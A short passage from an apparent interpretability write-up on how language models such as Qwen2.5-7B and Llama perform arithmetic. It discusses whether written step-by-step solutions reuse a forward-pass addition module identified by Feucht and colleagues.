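A model can therefore use the same weights to answer a short sum directly and to work through a longer one in text. The prompt can determine which method it uses, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B, and a model may use both within one solution. Direct answers to long sums also take several tokens, so they needn't come from a single forward pass.

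Written procedures still rely on short computations inside the network. To write "7+6=13" as part of a longer solution, Llama has to add 7 and 6 in the forward pass that produces "13". It may use the module in layer 18, although Feucht and colleagues tested that module only on standalone questions. If it does, a simulated procedure would consist of many runs of a compiled step, with the text carrying each result to the next run.
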